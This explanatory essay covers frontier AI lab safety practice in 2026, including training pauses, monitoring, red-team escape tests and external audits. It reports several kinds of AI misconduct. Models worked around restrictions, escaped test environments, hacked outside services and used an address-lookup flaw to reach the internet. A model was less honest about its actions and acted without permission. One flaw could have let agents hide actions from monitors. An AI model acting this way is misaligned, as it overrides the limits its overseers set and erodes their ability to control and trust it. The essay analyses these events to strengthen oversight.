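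The remaining guidelines assume that training will sometimes fail. Developers should attack their own test environments with versions of the model being trained, monitor the model's actions live, and set serious alerts to pause the run automatically. They should also store transcripts so that they can't be edited later, which prevents an agent from hiding what it did and lets investigators reconstruct an incident.

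The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and a list of good practices is not a safety case. A reviewer also needs to know what harm the run could do, how likely that harm is despite the safeguards, and what result would stop the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully carrying them out would greatly improve on current practice.

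### Restoring internal use after a pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company withdrew a model from internal use and later restored it. The model could work on its own for very long periods. While employees had limited, monitored access to it, OpenAI discovered that it sometimes worked around restrictions that earlier models had stayed within. Some sequences of steps looked harmless one at a time but led to a result nobody would have approved. The tests before internal use had missed this behavior.

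OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the first several weeks.

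This evidence is relevant because the tests came from real failures, but it is hard to weigh. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behavior, so a clean replay could mean that there was nothing to catch. And because OpenAI designed the safeguards around these failures, they may work less well on new ones. The weeks without a serious violation are also hard to weigh, because the company doesn't report the number of sessions. If there had been 300 independent sessions, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the violation rate at 1% of sessions, provided that the monitor would have noticed a violation.

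OpenAI has kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. Each adjustment could also make the monitor miss more of what it should catch, so each one needs its own test.

### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behavior.

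The company had previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An alert may take up to 30 minutes to reach them, so an agent could continue for about an hour after the monitor detects a problem.

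These measures didn't prevent another escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September, a model in training used an error in the handling of internet address lookups to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. This limits the delay after someone decides to stop a model, but not the time needed to notice a problem and decide.

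To decide whether training could resume, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from the strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no way for agents to get online both easily and unnoticed by its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult or that the monitors would detect.

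Deliberately attacking a system provides stronger evidence than waiting for the next accident, and these attacks did find serious faults. But a search that finds no faults supports a claim of safety only to the extent that it was thorough, and the next model may be a better attacker than the models that carried out these attacks. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not question this evidence before the decision to resume.

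### The shelved release

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra resembles a promotion gate keeping the incumbent, in this case GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the candidate was less honest about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. thezvi quotes the interview and approves of the decision.

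The decision shows that a safety test can stop a commercial release. To judge how strict the gate is, an outsider would also need to know the size of both regressions and how large a regression OpenAI was prepared to accept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to hold back a model that deceives its customers, so a model that customers like but that poses a risk to other people would be a harder test of the gate.

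OpenAI hopes to train new versions from the same base model. If it tries many versions, one may pass the tests by luck, so the final version will need fresh tests.

### Anthropic's policy and the argument about competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company manages risks from its most capable models. It used to commit the company to pausing development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The policy now relies on safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, such as the August report that discussed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

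The same evidence about a model can lead to different decisions depending on how far the company is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argues that if only the more careful developers slow down, less careful ones may catch up and leave everyone less safe. A pause by one laboratory would change which company leads but would not create a wider process for deciding what to do. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

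Every laboratory can make this argument, including one that overestimates its own caution. They might then all continue, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. An agreement could solve this, but Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

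Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a slower pace across the industry. thezvi wanted Anthropic to act alone, arguing that because it already had the best model, it could hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.

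Individual companies have paused for short periods. OpenAI has done so twice, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which Anthropic said was unrelated to any safety incident. These delays don't show that a company could stop for a year without losing its position.

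News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. Under its proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed agreed levels of capability. At the first level, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor the model's behavior.

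OpenAI suggests defining these levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI also calculated its published values on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

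### What outsiders can check

Laboratories have published many conclusions about their models, but checking those conclusions requires internal records.

| Published conclusion | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | The work records and the rating of each task |
| OpenAI's new monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions | Transcripts of every replay, including the misses |
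| Agents found no easy, hidden route to the internet | Logs of all escape attempts, with the time and computing used |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra | Results for both models on the same tests |

In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organizations examine some of its records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Its team of six has four months to examine four claims:

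- Training did not encourage models to undermine their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo can test the individual steps of a safety argument. It will see models, training data and flagged behavior that the public can't see, and then publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

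thezvi argues that OpenAI's safety program falls short of Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Talking to employees matters because they may know about failures that are missing from the records chosen for assessment. Anthropic plans to give its own evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

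Even evaluators with close access to a company may not establish whether it has fixed a problem. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, reported flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

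OpenAI says the new assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Illinois's annual audits of frontier developers don't begin until 2028. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case could bring OpenAI's internal records into evidence without its consent.
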